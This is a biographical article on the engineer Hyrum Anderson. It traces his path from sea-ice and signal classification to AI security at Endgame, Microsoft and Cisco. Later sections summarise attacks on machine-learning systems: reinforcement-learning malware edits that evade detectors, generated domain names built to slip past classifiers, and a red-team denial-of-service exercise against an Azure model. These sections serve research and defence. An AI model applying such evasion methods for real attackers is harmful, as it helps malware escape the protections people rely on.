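# Hyrum Anderson: a career from signal processing research to AI security

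## Career in outline and the early work on classifying signals, 2003–2014

Hyrum S. Anderson is an American electrical engineer who works on the security of artificial intelligence (AI). He trained in signal processing, the branch of engineering that extracts information from measurements such as radar returns and sound recordings. Most of his publications up to 2014 are in that field, and several address how a computer can recognise the source of a noisy, distorted or unfinished signal. He then moved into computer security. He attacked malware detectors and helped publish a benchmark for them at the company Endgame, and tested Microsoft's own AI systems while working there. Since 2022 he has worked on attack research, standards and products, first at the start-up Robust Intelligence and then at Cisco, which bought it. His title in Cisco's staff biography, *Hyrum Anderson*, is Director, Security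 and AI Engineering. He also co-founded the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security and co-wrote the book *Not With a Bug, But With a Sticker*.

### Posts and dates

Several of the dates below are uncertain. Most of the starting years come from The Org, a website of company organisation charts. Its account of Anderson's career begins in 2008 with a consulting job at a firm named Acclima and omits MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where he certainly worked. Dated papers establish some of the other dates. His master's thesis, *Polar Sea Ice Mapping for SeaWinds*, is dated August 2003, and an author's note in Anderson and Long's *Sea Ice Mapping Method for SeaWinds* (2005) places him at Lincoln Laboratory by March 2005.

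| Period | Organisation | Degree or post | How firm the dates are |
|---|---|---|---|
| to 2003 | Brigham Young University | B.S. and M.S., electrical engineering | Master's degree firm |
| by March 2005 to about 2006 | MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Researcher | Presence firm; start and end unknown |
| 2006–2010 | University of Washington | Ph.D., electrical engineering | Enrolment in 2007 and 2009 firm; first and last years unconfirmed |
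| 2010–2014 | Sandia National Laboratories | Principal Member of Technical Staff | Presence in 2012 and 2013 firm; first and last years unconfirmed |
| 2014–2015 | Mandiant, then FireEye | Principal researcher; security data scientist | Years unconfirmed |
| 2015–2020 | Endgame (Elastic from 2019) | Technical director of data science; chief scientist | Years unconfirmed |
| 2020–2022 | Microsoft | Principal Architect, trustworthy machine learning | Years unconfirmed |
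| from 2022 | Robust Intelligence | Distinguished Engineer; chief technology officer | Starting year unconfirmed |
| by February 2025 | Cisco | Director, Security and AI Engineering | Presence firm, from a dated article |

The biographies also differ on what he did in the early posts. According to Cisco, Anderson "directed security research" at Lincoln Laboratory, Sandia and Mandiant. USENIX's *Hyrum Anderson*, a conference biography from his Microsoft years, says more modestly that he "conducted research in information security and situational awareness" at those places. Two biographies from his time at Endgame, O'Reilly's *Hyrum Anderson* and InfoconDB's *Hyrum Anderson*, are nearly identical to it on this point. His published work fits the modest version better. In dblp's bibliography, *Hyrum S. Anderson*, the entries before 2016 cover radar, laser imaging, sonar, electron microscopy and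 statistics, and none is about computer security. National laboratories don't publish everything, so the list can't rule out security work at Lincoln or Sandia, but it doesn't support the claim that he directed any.

### Terms

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, using patterns learned from labelled examples. The classes might be ice and water, or harmless file and malware. A feature is a measured property of the input that the classifier uses to choose the class.

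Anderson's later work is in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output for it. A poisoning attack corrupts the data used to train a model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see a model's outputs but not its internals. A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags as harmful. An AI red team attacks its own organisation's AI systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The AI supply chain is the outside models, datasets and software that an organisation uses to build an AI system.

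### Sea ice and yesterday's map

Anderson's first classifier sorted patches of polar sea into ice and open water. His adviser at Brigham Young was David Long, an engineer who had worked on NASA's radar instruments. The data came from one of those instruments, SeaWinds, which was launched aboard the QuikSCAT satellite in June 1999. SeaWinds sent down two microwave beams, one vertically and one horizontally polarised, and measured how much of each came back. It covered nearly 90 per cent of the Earth each day and worked through cloud and polar night. Climate researchers want maps of sea ice, and the SeaWinds project also needed them to estimate ocean winds, because the wind estimates are not valid over ice.

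Each pixel, about 4.5 kilometres across, had four features: the strength of the horizontally polarised return, the ratio of the vertical return to the horizontal, and how much each return varied over 24 hours. Ice scatters more energy back than water does, and its return changes little from pass to pass, while waves make the return from the ocean fluctuate. Water also reflects the vertical beam more strongly than the horizontal one.

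Long and Q. P. Remund had already developed a method that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration used for daily maps. It treated the features as bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, made a noisy first map, then cleaned it with filters and limits on how far the ice could have moved since the day before. The cleaning smoothed away detail and deleted any ice detached from the main sheet. In the thesis, Anderson analysed and improved this algorithm, then built a replacement, published with Long in 2005.

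The replacement is a Bayes classifier: it combines the evidence from a measurement with a prior belief, and picks the answer with the lower expected cost. Yesterday's map supplies the prior. Write $h_{\text{ice}}(x)$ for how often ice pixels show the feature values $x$, and $h_{\text{water}}(x)$ for the same count among water pixels. Write $L_{\text{ice}}$ and $L_{\text{water}}$ for the penalties on calling this particular pixel ice or water. The pixel becomes ice if

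$$h_{\text{ice}}(x)\,L_{\text{water}} > h_{\text{water}}(x)\,L_{\text{ice}}.$$

Deep inside the previous day's ice, Anderson and Long set a penalty of 1 for calling a pixel water and 0.05 for calling it ice, so the water count has to be more than twenty times the ice count before the pixel changes class. Far out at sea, the penalties are reversed. Around the previous day's ice edge, they are equal, and the classification depends only on the radar measurement. This neutral band starts wide because ice can drift as much as 25 kilometres in a day and the previous day's map may be wrong. The program then repeats the classification, updating its counts from the latest map and narrowing the band each time, until the map stops changing.

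Errors can compound in a loop of this kind, because water wrongly labelled as ice changes how the program identifies ice in the next round. To limit this, Anderson and Long used 50 earlier maps spread over 2001 to learn the typical shapes that the ice and water counts take through the seasons, then forced each new set of counts towards a mixture of those shapes. Random errors mostly drop out because they don't fit the shapes, but Anderson and Long acknowledged that systematic errors may survive.

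They ran the method on the Arctic for every day of 2001 and compared the results with three other sources. The results agreed closely with the Remund–Long maps for much of the year, but this was the weakest check because the new method was trained on those maps and used them as its starting point. Where the two differed, the new method usually showed less ice. It kept stretches of open water inside the pack that the older method filled in, and in summer it also misclassified melting ice as ocean.

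The second comparison was with a radiometer, a different kind of sensor that measures natural microwave emission. NASA uses its data to estimate the percentage of ice in each area. In summer the new ice edge followed the line of 30 per cent ice. In winter it followed the 40 to 50 per cent range, and Anderson and Long changed the settings to bring it down to between 30 and 40. Because they adjusted the settings to fit the radiometer data, the improved winter figure no longer counts as a test against those data.

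For the third check, Anderson and Long laid the ice edges over a handful of detailed radar images from the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-1 and compared them by eye. North-east of Greenland in mid-June the match was excellent, and off Greenland's north-west coast the new method picked out small openings in the ice near a larger one. East of Svalbard on 12 January, both SeaWinds methods put the edge too far in, perhaps because the ice was growing between the two satellites' passes. Anderson and Long conceded that they had chosen their settings "somewhat arbitrarily", and that the older algorithm, which had no settings to tune, was very robust, while theirs might not be.

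### Signals with echoes

Anderson was at Lincoln Laboratory by the time the sea-ice paper appeared. Little of his work there is public. dblp lists a 2006 conference paper he wrote with three co-authors on real-time three-dimensional imaging by ladar (radar that uses laser light), and its date is consistent with his time there.

At the University of Washington his adviser was Maya Gupta, and the Office of Naval Research paid for the work. He described the problem in plain words in the University of Washington Department of Electrical Engineering's *EEK* (2009), an annual research review. Suppose there are clean recordings of two similar whales, made in the open ocean, and the task is to tell the same whales apart in Puget Sound. There the sound reaches the microphone by several routes, off the surface, the bottom and the shore, and the copies overlap amid shipping noise. Engineers call this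 multipath. The received signal $z$ is the clean call $x$ after passing through an unknown filter $h$, with noise on top:

$$z = h * x + \text{noise},$$

where the star stands for convolution, the operation that adds up delayed and scaled copies of $x$. The filter is the list of delays and strengths.

The usual approach at the time was to estimate the clean signal without knowing the filter ("blind deconvolution"), then classify the estimate. The first step did not use the labelled examples, even though they show what clean signals look like. In *Joint Deconvolution and Classification for Signals with Multipath*, Gupta, Anderson and Chen (2007) combined the two steps. For every training signal, their method estimates the filter that would best turn that signal into the received one. It then chooses the class of the training signal whose filter is sparsest, meaning closest to being all zeros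 except for a few spikes.

Sparsity is a sensible criterion because a complicated enough filter can turn almost any signal into almost any other, so a good fit alone proves little. For example, if a whale's call arrives directly and then again three samples later at half strength, a filter applied to that whale's original call needs only two non-zero entries, 1 and 0.5, to reproduce the received signal. A filter applied to a different whale's call needs a long string of entries, because it must also turn one whale's call into the other's.

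In simulations, Gupta and colleagues compared this with blind deconvolution followed by a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a signal the label of the most similar training example. The joint method did better at low and moderate noise, and the two performed about equally in severe noise. By 2009 Anderson had a second version that described the echoes only roughly, by the mean and spread of their effect on the features. He reported that it beat the two-stage approach and could work with weak signals, though the short article has no figures. A longer journal paper with Gupta and two others, "Channel-Robust Classifiers", followed in 2011.

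### Deciding before all the data arrive

At Sandia, a US nuclear-security laboratory in Albuquerque, Anderson worked in the Data Analysis and Data Exploitation department and kept collaborating with Gupta and her student Nathan Parrish. They studied how to tell when a classifier has seen enough data to make a reliable decision. *Early Time-Series Classification with Reliability Guarantee*, a Sandia report (Anderson, Parrish and Gupta, 2012), gives missile defence as the motivation, because a defender has to identify the type of an approaching target long before it arrives. The journal version, *Classifying With Confidence From Incomplete Information* (Parrish, Anderson and colleagues, 2013), instead discusses medical tests and networks of sensors with limited power. The mathematics is the same in both, and neither uses missile data.

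Their central notion is reliability, the probability that the label given on partial data matches the label that the same classifier would give on the complete data. This differs from accuracy. If the classifier would get the complete signal wrong, then a reliable early decision is the same wrong answer sooner. In symbols, let $z$ be the part of the signal seen so far, $X$ the still unknown features of the complete signal, and $\hat g$ the classifier. The user sets a threshold $\tau$, say 0.9, and the ideal rule is to announce class $g$ as soon as

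$$P(\hat g(X) = g \mid Z = z) \ge \tau$$

and otherwise to wait for more data.

Computing that probability exactly is generally infeasible, so the method uses a more cautious test. It learns from the training examples how early parts of a signal relate to later parts, and uses this to predict the mean $m$ and covariance $R$ of the complete features. The covariance describes how uncertain each feature is and how the features vary together. The method then draws a region $A$ around the predicted mean that holds at least a share $\tau$ of the probability. If all of $A$ lies on one side of the classifier's decision boundary, the classifier assigns the signal to that side's class. If $A$ crosses the boundary, it waits for more of the signal. Any signal that passes this test would also pass the ideal one, but some signals that would pass the ideal test fail this one, because part of $A$ can cross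 the boundary even when nearly all the probability lies on one side.

How far $A$ extends depends on how much one is willing to assume. With $d$ features, the region is the set of points satisfying

$$(x-m)^T R^{-1}(x-m) \le \delta.$$

Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and covariance, gives $\delta = d/(1-\tau)$. If the features are Gaussian and independent, $\delta$ comes from the chi-squared distribution and is much smaller. For a linear boundary $\beta^T x + b = 0$, the check needs no search because the minimum and maximum of the left-hand side over the region are exactly $\beta^T m + b \pm \sqrt{\delta}\,\lVert R^{1/2}\beta\rVert$.

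In an example with invented numbers, a classifier has two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a straight boundary that depends on only one of them. The mean predicted from the partial signal lies 0.6 from the boundary, and the user wants $\tau = 0.9$.

- Chebyshev: $\delta = 2/(1-0.9) = 20$, and the region reaches $\sqrt{20} \times 0.2 \approx 0.89$ from the mean. It crosses the boundary, so the rule waits.
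- Gaussian: $\delta = 4.605$, and the region reaches $\sqrt{4.605} \times 0.2 \approx 0.43$. It stops short of the boundary, so the rule decides.

If the features are Gaussian, 0.6 is three standard deviations, and the chance that the complete signal falls on the predicted side is about 99.9 per cent. The ideal rule would have decided at any distance beyond 0.26. So even the less conservative region is still conservative, and the Chebyshev region requires much more evidence than the user asked for.

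The rule was also cautious in the experiments. Parrish and colleagues used fifteen public datasets from an archive at the University of California, Riverside, including fetal heart recordings, the changing brightness of stars, hand gestures and Italian electricity demand. They revealed each test signal one sample at a time, applied the rule at every step, and recorded when it first assigned a label and whether that label matched the final one. On the three datasets where they compared ways of drawing the region, measured reliability always exceeded $\tau$ by a wide margin. Even with $\tau$ at 0.001, it was around 90 per cent or higher. The threshold is therefore a minimum and doesn't predict how often early labels will match the final ones. The rule took longest to decide with the Chebyshev region in every case.

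The main comparison used fourteen of the datasets, the Gaussian region, and local quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a Gaussian to the nearest training examples of each class. The chief competing method was ECTS, by Zhengzheng Xing and colleagues. For each training signal, ECTS takes the other training signals that have it as their nearest neighbour and finds the earliest moment from which that group stays the same to the end. It has a parameter that trades speed against reliability, but no setting guarantees a particular level of reliability. The comparison also included two simple baselines that classified every signal at one fixed time.

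The new rule gave the best combination of earliness and reliability except on three datasets at the lowest threshold, 0.001. The paper points out that part of the rule's lead over ECTS arose because ECTS imitates a nearest-neighbour classifier, which was less accurate to begin with on most of these datasets. The time saved could also be modest. On one artificial dataset with signals 128 samples long, the rule typically waited for more than 100 samples.

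Slow computation was a problem at first. With the raw samples as features, a single check at the start of a star's 1,024-sample light curve took almost 16 seconds. Compressing the curve to 26 features cut this to 2 milliseconds.

The star data also showed that the usefulness of a reliable early decision depends on the quality of the full-data decision it is meant to match, a limit that Anderson and colleagues discussed in the Sandia report. The classifier's accuracy on these data barely changed after the first 200 samples, yet the rule still aimed to match the label at sample 1,024. It would have done better to treat the first 200 as the complete signal. The "guarantee" in the report's title also holds only if test signals come from the same distribution as the training signals. That assumption is reasonable for stars and heartbeats but much less safe for a missile whose designers want it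 to be mistaken for something else, a case neither publication addresses.

The work appears in later literature on early classification. The 2020 review *Approaches and Applications of Early Classification of Time Series* describes a rule with a preset reliability threshold, built on the same two types of classifier that Parrish and colleagues tested.

According to The Org's dates, Anderson left Sandia in 2014 for Mandiant, a security company that FireEye already owned, and moved to FireEye Labs in 2015 as a security data scientist. There is no public record of what he did in either post. His only 2014 paper in dblp is about imaging moving targets with radar, and the next entries, from 2016, are about the domain names that malware generates to reach its operators. He also kept an interest in early time-series classification, the problem he had worked on at Sandia. His O'Reilly and InfoconDB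 biographies from his time at Endgame still listed it among his research interests, alongside large-scale malware classification.

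## Endgame: attacking malware detectors and publishing a benchmark, 2015–2019

The reliability rule that Anderson helped develop at Sandia is dependable only when new signals resemble the training examples. Malware writers try to break that resemblance by altering their programs until a detector classifies them as harmless. At Endgame, a security company, Anderson attacked machine-learning detectors in the same way and tested whether the results could improve the detectors.

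Endgame sold endpoint protection, security software that runs on an organisation's own computers. SiliconANGLE's *Elastic turns $234M Endgame deal into new endpoint protection product* (2019) names the US Air Force as a customer. The article describes the later Elastic version as a program that looks for malware, phishing and attacks that hijack legitimate software, and can work without sending data to the cloud.

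Anderson led research on using machine learning to detect attackers and their tools, according to his InfoconDB biography. The Org lists him as chief scientist from 2015, but that is probably too early. He was listed as Technical Director of Data Science for his 2017 talk *Bot vs. Bot for Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, and eWeek, reporting on a talk he gave that summer, called him Principal Data Scientist. He was chief scientist by February 2019, when Endgame (2019) used that title in a press release.

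### Domain names that look ordinary

Malware on an infected machine usually needs to contact its operator. If it always used the same web domain, defenders could block that domain. Many malware families therefore carry a domain generation algorithm, which turns a starting number into hundreds or tens of thousands of new domain names a day. The operator knows the starting number and has to register only one of the names, while defenders have to block them all. One defence is a classifier that predicts from the name alone whether an algorithm produced it.

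In *DeepDGA*, Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016) built a generative adversarial network, in which a generator and a detector train against each other. They first trained an autoencoder on a list of the million most popular web domains. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. They used the compressing half as the detector and the rebuilding half as the generator, and added one new trainable layer to each.

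In each round, the detector's new layer learned to separate real names from generated ones. The generator's new layer then learned to turn 20 random numbers into names that the detector would classify as real. Generators of this kind often produce the same output repeatedly, so Anderson and colleagues also trained the detector on generated names from earlier rounds to discourage this. The generator improved little after three rounds. The names it generated included "laner" and "firiaps".

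They then tried the names on a different kind of detector, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used hand-designed features such as the length of the name and the ratio of vowels to consonants. When they trained it on ordinary names, names from ten malware families and names from DeepDGA, it caught only 48 per cent of the DeepDGA names. Anderson and colleagues called this a 25-fold improvement in avoiding detection over the next best algorithms, which they said the forest caught 98 per cent of the time. In their results table, however, the forest caught 85 per cent of the names from one family, so it missed DeepDGA names about three and a half times as often as names from that family.

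The benefit for detection was small. Anderson and colleagues left out one malware family at a time, trained the forest on the other nine, and measured how much of the missing family it caught at a 1 per cent false positive rate. They then repeated the test with 10,000 DeepDGA names added to the training data. Detection rose by four percentage points for three families and by one point for a fourth, stayed the same for four others, and fell by two and three points for the remaining two. The paper reports that the average rose from 68 to 70 per cent, but its figures for the ten families average 82.2 per cent before and 83.0 after. Anderson and colleagues also warned that training on such names could increase false alarms, because the names imitate real ones.

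### Altering malware so that it still runs

Altering a program is harder than generating a domain name, which only has to use permitted characters. An attacker can shift every pixel of a photograph slightly and still have a photograph, but a careless change to a program can stop it from running or disable the part that does the damage. Several earlier attacks on malware detectors avoided this problem by changing only the list of features given to the detector, without producing a file.

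Anderson and four colleagues at Endgame and the University of Virginia wanted an attack that produced working files and assumed as little as possible about what the attacker knows. Some attacks require knowledge of the detector's internal workings, and others require its score for how suspicious each file is. Their black-box attack used only the detector's verdict of "malicious" or "harmless". They published a first version as *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (2017) and a fuller one as *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018). "Static" means that the detector examines a file without running it, and "PE" is the format of Windows programs.

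Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and reward. In the 2018 version, the agent received a list of 2,350 numbers describing the current malware file, then chose from about ten kinds of edit, each meant to alter the file without changing what it does. The reward was 10 if the detector then classified the file as harmless and 0 if it didn't. The agent had up to ten edits to get each file past the detector, and 50,000 edits in total to learn from.

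Most edits earn nothing, so the agent has to work out which early edits lead to a later success. It does this by estimating the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, an evasion on the third edit would be worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ at the first edit, so training favors evasions that take fewer edits.

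The target was a set of decision trees trained on 100,000 files. At the chosen threshold, it caught about 90 per cent of malware with a false positive rate of about 1 per cent. Anderson and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of four malware collections and tested each on 200 files new to both the agent and the detector, excluding any that the detector already missed. For comparison, they also made random edits.

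| Malware collection | Evasion rate, agent | Evasion rate, random edits | Median edits per success, agent | Median edits per success, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusShare (mixed) | 24% | 23% | 2 | 2 |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Virut (a virus family) | 10% | 9% | 4 | 5.5 |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The agent's lead is small. Each test used at most 200 files, so one percentage point is two files or fewer, and even the three-point lead on ransomware could be chance. The agent did tend to succeed in fewer edits. On three of the four collections, the same kind of edit produced the most successes for both methods, so the detector had a weakness that was easy to find without any learning.

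The 2017 version had given a similar result against an earlier detector, with evasion rates of 16 per cent for the black-box agent and 13 per cent for random edits. An agent that could also see the detector's score reached only 14 per cent. Anderson and colleagues suggested that this agent had favoured small immediate rewards over larger ones later.

They also uploaded altered files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. In the 2018 study, the median number of engines that flagged a VirusShare file fell from 54 to 26 after the agent's edits and to 16 after random edits. Many engines were evidently sensitive to superficial changes, but the trained agent again had no clear advantage. Anderson and colleagues cautioned that the engines on VirusTotal are not the vendors' full products.

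The agent's description of each file also used the same features as the detector, which probably made the attack easier than it would be in practice. When the researchers ran ten of the altered VirusShare files, only eight worked. Malware often doesn't strictly follow the file format, and the editing software couldn't always handle this. If the same proportion held throughout, the 24 per cent evasion rate would fall to about 19 per cent, counting only evasions by files that still worked.

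To test retraining, Anderson and colleagues added the 1,543 evasive ransomware files from the agent's training to the detector's training data. The same agent's evasion rate fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The drop amounts to at most eight files, and they didn't train a new agent to attack the retrained detector. The editing software also left recognisable traces in the files it altered, so the detector may have learned to spot the software rather than the malware, a risk they pointed out.

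Publicity for the work was less careful. The abstract of the *Bot vs. Bot* talk described altered malware as having "a good chance of evading" the detector, but the measured chance was about one in six. *Def Con*, Truță's (2017) article for the antivirus company Bitdefender, had the headline "artificially-intelligent malware goes undetected" and opened with Elon Musk's warnings about the end of civilisation.

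### EMBER

Researchers had no large public collection of harmless and malicious files on which to compare malware detectors. Poor training data may have weakened one free tool, the Adobe Malware Classifier. Its examples of harmless software were mostly Windows's own files, and critics suspected that it had learned to recognise Windows components instead of malware. When Anderson and Roth tried it on their new test set in *EMBER* (2018), it flagged 53 per cent of the harmless files as malicious, though they noted that its age might also be to blame.

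EMBER describes 1.1 million Windows files. The training set has 300,000 malicious files, 300,000 harmless ones and 300,000 without labels. The test set has 100,000 malicious files and 100,000 harmless ones. The test files date from November and December 2017, later than the training files, because a detector in use also has to judge software that appeared after it was trained.

Anderson and Roth released features of the files instead of the files themselves. Copyright prevents people from sharing many harmless programs, VirusTotal's terms forbid sharing files obtained there, and a large collection of live malware would be dangerous to researchers who don't know how to handle it. The features include file size, the functions a program imports from Windows, and the frequency of each byte value. The dataset also has a digital fingerprint of every file, so that researchers with their own access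 could find the original. Anderson and Roth released the code for extracting the same features from other files as well.

They also released a baseline classifier made of 100 decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They compared it with MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes and learns its own features. Preparing the data for the trees took 20 hours on a 2015 laptop, and training took another three. MalConv needed ten days on two graphics processors. The table converts the two classifiers' detection rates into numbers of files.

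| Detector | False alarms, at most | Malware caught | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 100 (0.1%) | 92,990 | 7,010 |
| MalConv | 100 (0.1%) | 92,200 | 7,800 |
| Decision trees | 1,000 (1%) | 98,200 | 1,800 |
| MalConv | 1,000 (1%) | 97,300 | 2,700 |

The trees outperformed MalConv by a small margin, even though Anderson and Roth had not tuned them. MalConv may have been at a slight disadvantage, because the two researchers had limited memory and had to train it on smaller batches than its inventors had used.

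A test set that is half malware makes these detectors look more useful than they would be in an office. Suppose a company scans a million files, 1,000 of them malicious. At the stricter setting, the trees would catch about 930 and raise about 999 false alarms, so more than half of the alerts would be wrong. At the looser setting, they would catch 982 and raise 9,990 false alarms. Vendors therefore prefer strict settings, which let more malware through.

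The test was also easy, as Anderson and Roth acknowledged. They labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and harmless only if none had. This excluded most of the doubtful cases, where a new detector would be most useful.

### How the benchmark has aged

Anderson, listed under Cisco, also co-authored the successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), which contains 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. It adds Android, Linux and PDF files, and lowers the threshold for labelling a file malicious to detection by five unrelated antivirus products. Its baseline detector caught 94.48 per cent of malware at a 1 per cent false positive rate, compared with more than 98.2 per cent for the 2018 baseline on its own test. The files and labels differ, so the lower figure probably reflects a harder test.

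The main addition is a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. Joyce and colleagues scored detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that ranks every malicious file above every harmless one. Their general detector scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.572 on the challenge files mixed with harmless ones. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the measure tends to fall when malware makes up a smaller share of the files. But a detector scored 0.899 on 2,709 files from malware families absent from its training data. Malware made up an even smaller share of that test, so the smaller share alone can't explain the low challenge score.

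In a retrospective within the same paper, the original EMBER team counted more than 600 citations from over 350 institutions. Of a sample of citing papers sorted with the help of GPT-4o, 36 per cent were about defence and 18 per cent about attack. The team also mentioned competitions in attacking and defending malware detectors, such as one that Microsoft ran in 2021.

The old classifier remains a popular target. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, attacked the version trained on EMBER's 2018 data because so much earlier research had used it. They ran five attack tools in six configurations and kept the best result for each file. In a collection sorted by malware family, 98.35 per cent of the files that the classifier had originally caught now evaded it, as did 92.20 per cent in a second collection sorted by type.

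Those rates are a poor guide to how current detectors would perform. The 2018 classifier caught only 42.1 per cent of the first collection before anyone altered the files, while the EMBER2024 classifier caught 97.6 per cent, and the attack tools Košťál and Jureček tried against the newer classifier had a low success rate. Košťál and Jureček also didn't check whether the altered files still ran. Anderson and colleagues had found that two of their ten did not.

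### The argument over publishing attack tools

Anderson and colleagues released the code for their evasion study under the name gym-malware. Anyone could use it to train an agent against a detector of their choice. One objection to the release is that criminals can download the code too. Trend Micro, a security company, warns that professional testers can "inadvertently contribute" to the stock of tools and knowledge from which criminals build malware. In a 2026 case described by Sophos, another security company, an attacker instructed AI agents to read a security firm's published articles, extract the techniques and reproduce them in a test environment. Both examples concern security research in general, not gym-malware.

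In the 2017 paper, Anderson and colleagues argued for releasing the tool because defenders could use it to find their detectors' weaknesses and retrain them before attackers exploited those weaknesses. In 2018, they also argued that their black-box attack was a realistic test because it resembled what real attackers do. But the trained agent was little better for an attacker than random editing, and the retrained detector was only slightly harder to evade.

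The tool's influence on later research was larger. Košťál and Jureček call it "pioneering" and say it inspired much of the later work. MAB-Malware, a later tool based on reinforcement learning, evaded open-source detectors 74 to 97 per cent of the time, according to its developers. Košťál and Jureček used that tool and others to build a public collection of altered malware for defenders to train on, though attackers could study it too.

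Anderson also contributed to a broader report on this problem, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed how criminals, states and others might misuse AI within about five years. It grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors are listed in order of contribution, with Anderson's Endgame colleague Bobby Filar tenth and Anderson eleventh. The report predicted that AI would make attacks cheaper by doing work that had required skilled people, which is what the attacker in the Sophos case was attempting.

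Brundage and colleagues urged researchers to let the risk of misuse influence what they study and to warn those affected when they foresee harm. They also proposed exploring risk assessments before publication in areas of special concern. Gym-malware had come out seven months earlier. EMBER, released in April 2018, was safer in one respect because it contained no live malware. But it included a trained classifier, which attackers as well as researchers could probe as often as they liked.

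### A conference and the sale of Endgame

Anderson also co-founded the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) with the data scientist Keegan Hines. In *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security*, Hines recalled that there were plenty of conferences on security and on machine learning, but few places where people working on both could meet. He and Anderson organised the first CAMLIS at short notice. It was running by 2019, when Phil Roth presented improvements to EMBER there, and Anderson was still its co-chair during his time at Microsoft, according to USENIX. The CAMLIS organisers ask for experiments in applying AI to security, and accept short abstracts as well as full papers. *Applied Machine Learning for Information Security* (Samtani, Raff and Anderson, 2024) still described the conference as "an emerging venue".

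Elastic, known for its search software, bought Endgame in 2019 for 234 million dollars. It planned to connect Endgame's product to its own tools for storing and analysing security data, and in October it launched Elastic Endpoint Security, built on Endgame's technology. Anderson doesn't seem to have remained chief scientist after the sale. The Org lists him at Elastic in 2019 as Technical Lead, Security Protections, and at Microsoft the following year.

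## Microsoft: testing the company's own AI systems, 2020–2022

Around the start of 2020, Anderson joined what he called "a startup inside Microsoft", a small group set up to work out how to secure AI systems. By February 2021 the group was called Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning, after Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. In June 2021, in *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect*, an episode of the company's podcast Security Unlocked, he said his job as principal architect included a little coding and a little public speaking.

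Anderson distinguished three risks of machine learning: a system may be inaccurate, it may treat some people unfairly, or someone may deliberately turn it against its owner. His team worked on deliberate attacks and left the other two risks mainly to colleagues elsewhere in the company. Some members attacked Microsoft's systems, and others used the findings to build defensive tools for Microsoft and its customers. By mid-2021 he led both groups. He hoped that companies would handle AI security through their ordinary security programmes rather than in a separate department.

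### Who founded the AI Red Team

Anderson's biographies describe his role in Microsoft's AI Red Team in three different ways. Cisco says he founded the team and chaired its governing board. Splunk's *Hyrum Anderson's Blog Posts* calls him a founding member. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that hosted one of his talks, says he "organized" the team and, as chair of the board, oversaw its first exercises on production systems.

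Microsoft dates the team to 2018, when Anderson was still at Endgame. In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a 2024 article on Microsoft's website, Ray names Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who still led the team at the time, as its founder. Siva Kumar made the same claim in a 2025 SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*. Anderson's comments to Security Unlocked in 2021 support it. He said that Siva Kumar had championed the work for several years before recruiting him to help lead it.

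The team Anderson joined seems to have been very small. "I was the red team", he said of his early days, when he accompanied Azure's conventional red team as its machine-learning specialist. By mid-2021 his colleague Will Pearce, who knew both security operations and machine learning, could run a whole exercise alone. The Foresight Institute's verb therefore fits best. Siva Kumar founded the team, and Anderson helped lead it and make it capable of regular attacks. The chairmanship is harder to confirm, because neither Ray nor Microsoft, in its own 2023 account of the team, mentions a governing board or Anderson.

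### An attack on a cloud service

Anderson described one of the early exercises in a February 2021 talk at USENIX Enigma, a security conference. The target was a system that automatically assigned hardware to cloud computing requests. According to SoS-VO's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, a summary of press coverage of the talk, the red team recreated the system offline and found inputs that could cause a denial of service, in which legitimate users lose access.

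An entry in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, probably concerns the same exercise. It describes in general terms how the AI Red Team tried to disrupt an internal Azure service. The attackers found a valid account and copied data out of the company's systems. They also tried misleading inputs, first offline and then against the live service. Anderson recalled in the podcast that he told two members of the Azure red team what a machine-learning model would probably look like on the network, that they found it, and that after he worked out how to break it, they completed the operation.

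Most of that sequence is ordinary intrusion. The offline copy let the team experiment without touching the live service, but they needed access and data to build it. This is the basis for the main lesson in the abstract of *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021), that access controls and permissions were still the most important protection for a machine-learning system. Anderson also warned that a model isn't safe just because outsiders can't reach it directly, since an attacker can influence it through other parts of the system.

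The public accounts don't list what Microsoft repaired. According to them, Anderson advised other companies to protect the data and the model, and to add a check that stops the model from assigning far more hardware than a request needs. The accounts also don't specify how much the team disrupted the live service, so the exercise is better evidence of how an attacker could reach such a model than of how much damage would follow.

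Anderson told the Enigma audience that almost 90 per cent of organisations were not equipped to protect their models. The figure appears to come from a Microsoft survey in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools. That is a small sample for a claim about organisations in general.

### The threat matrix and Counterfit

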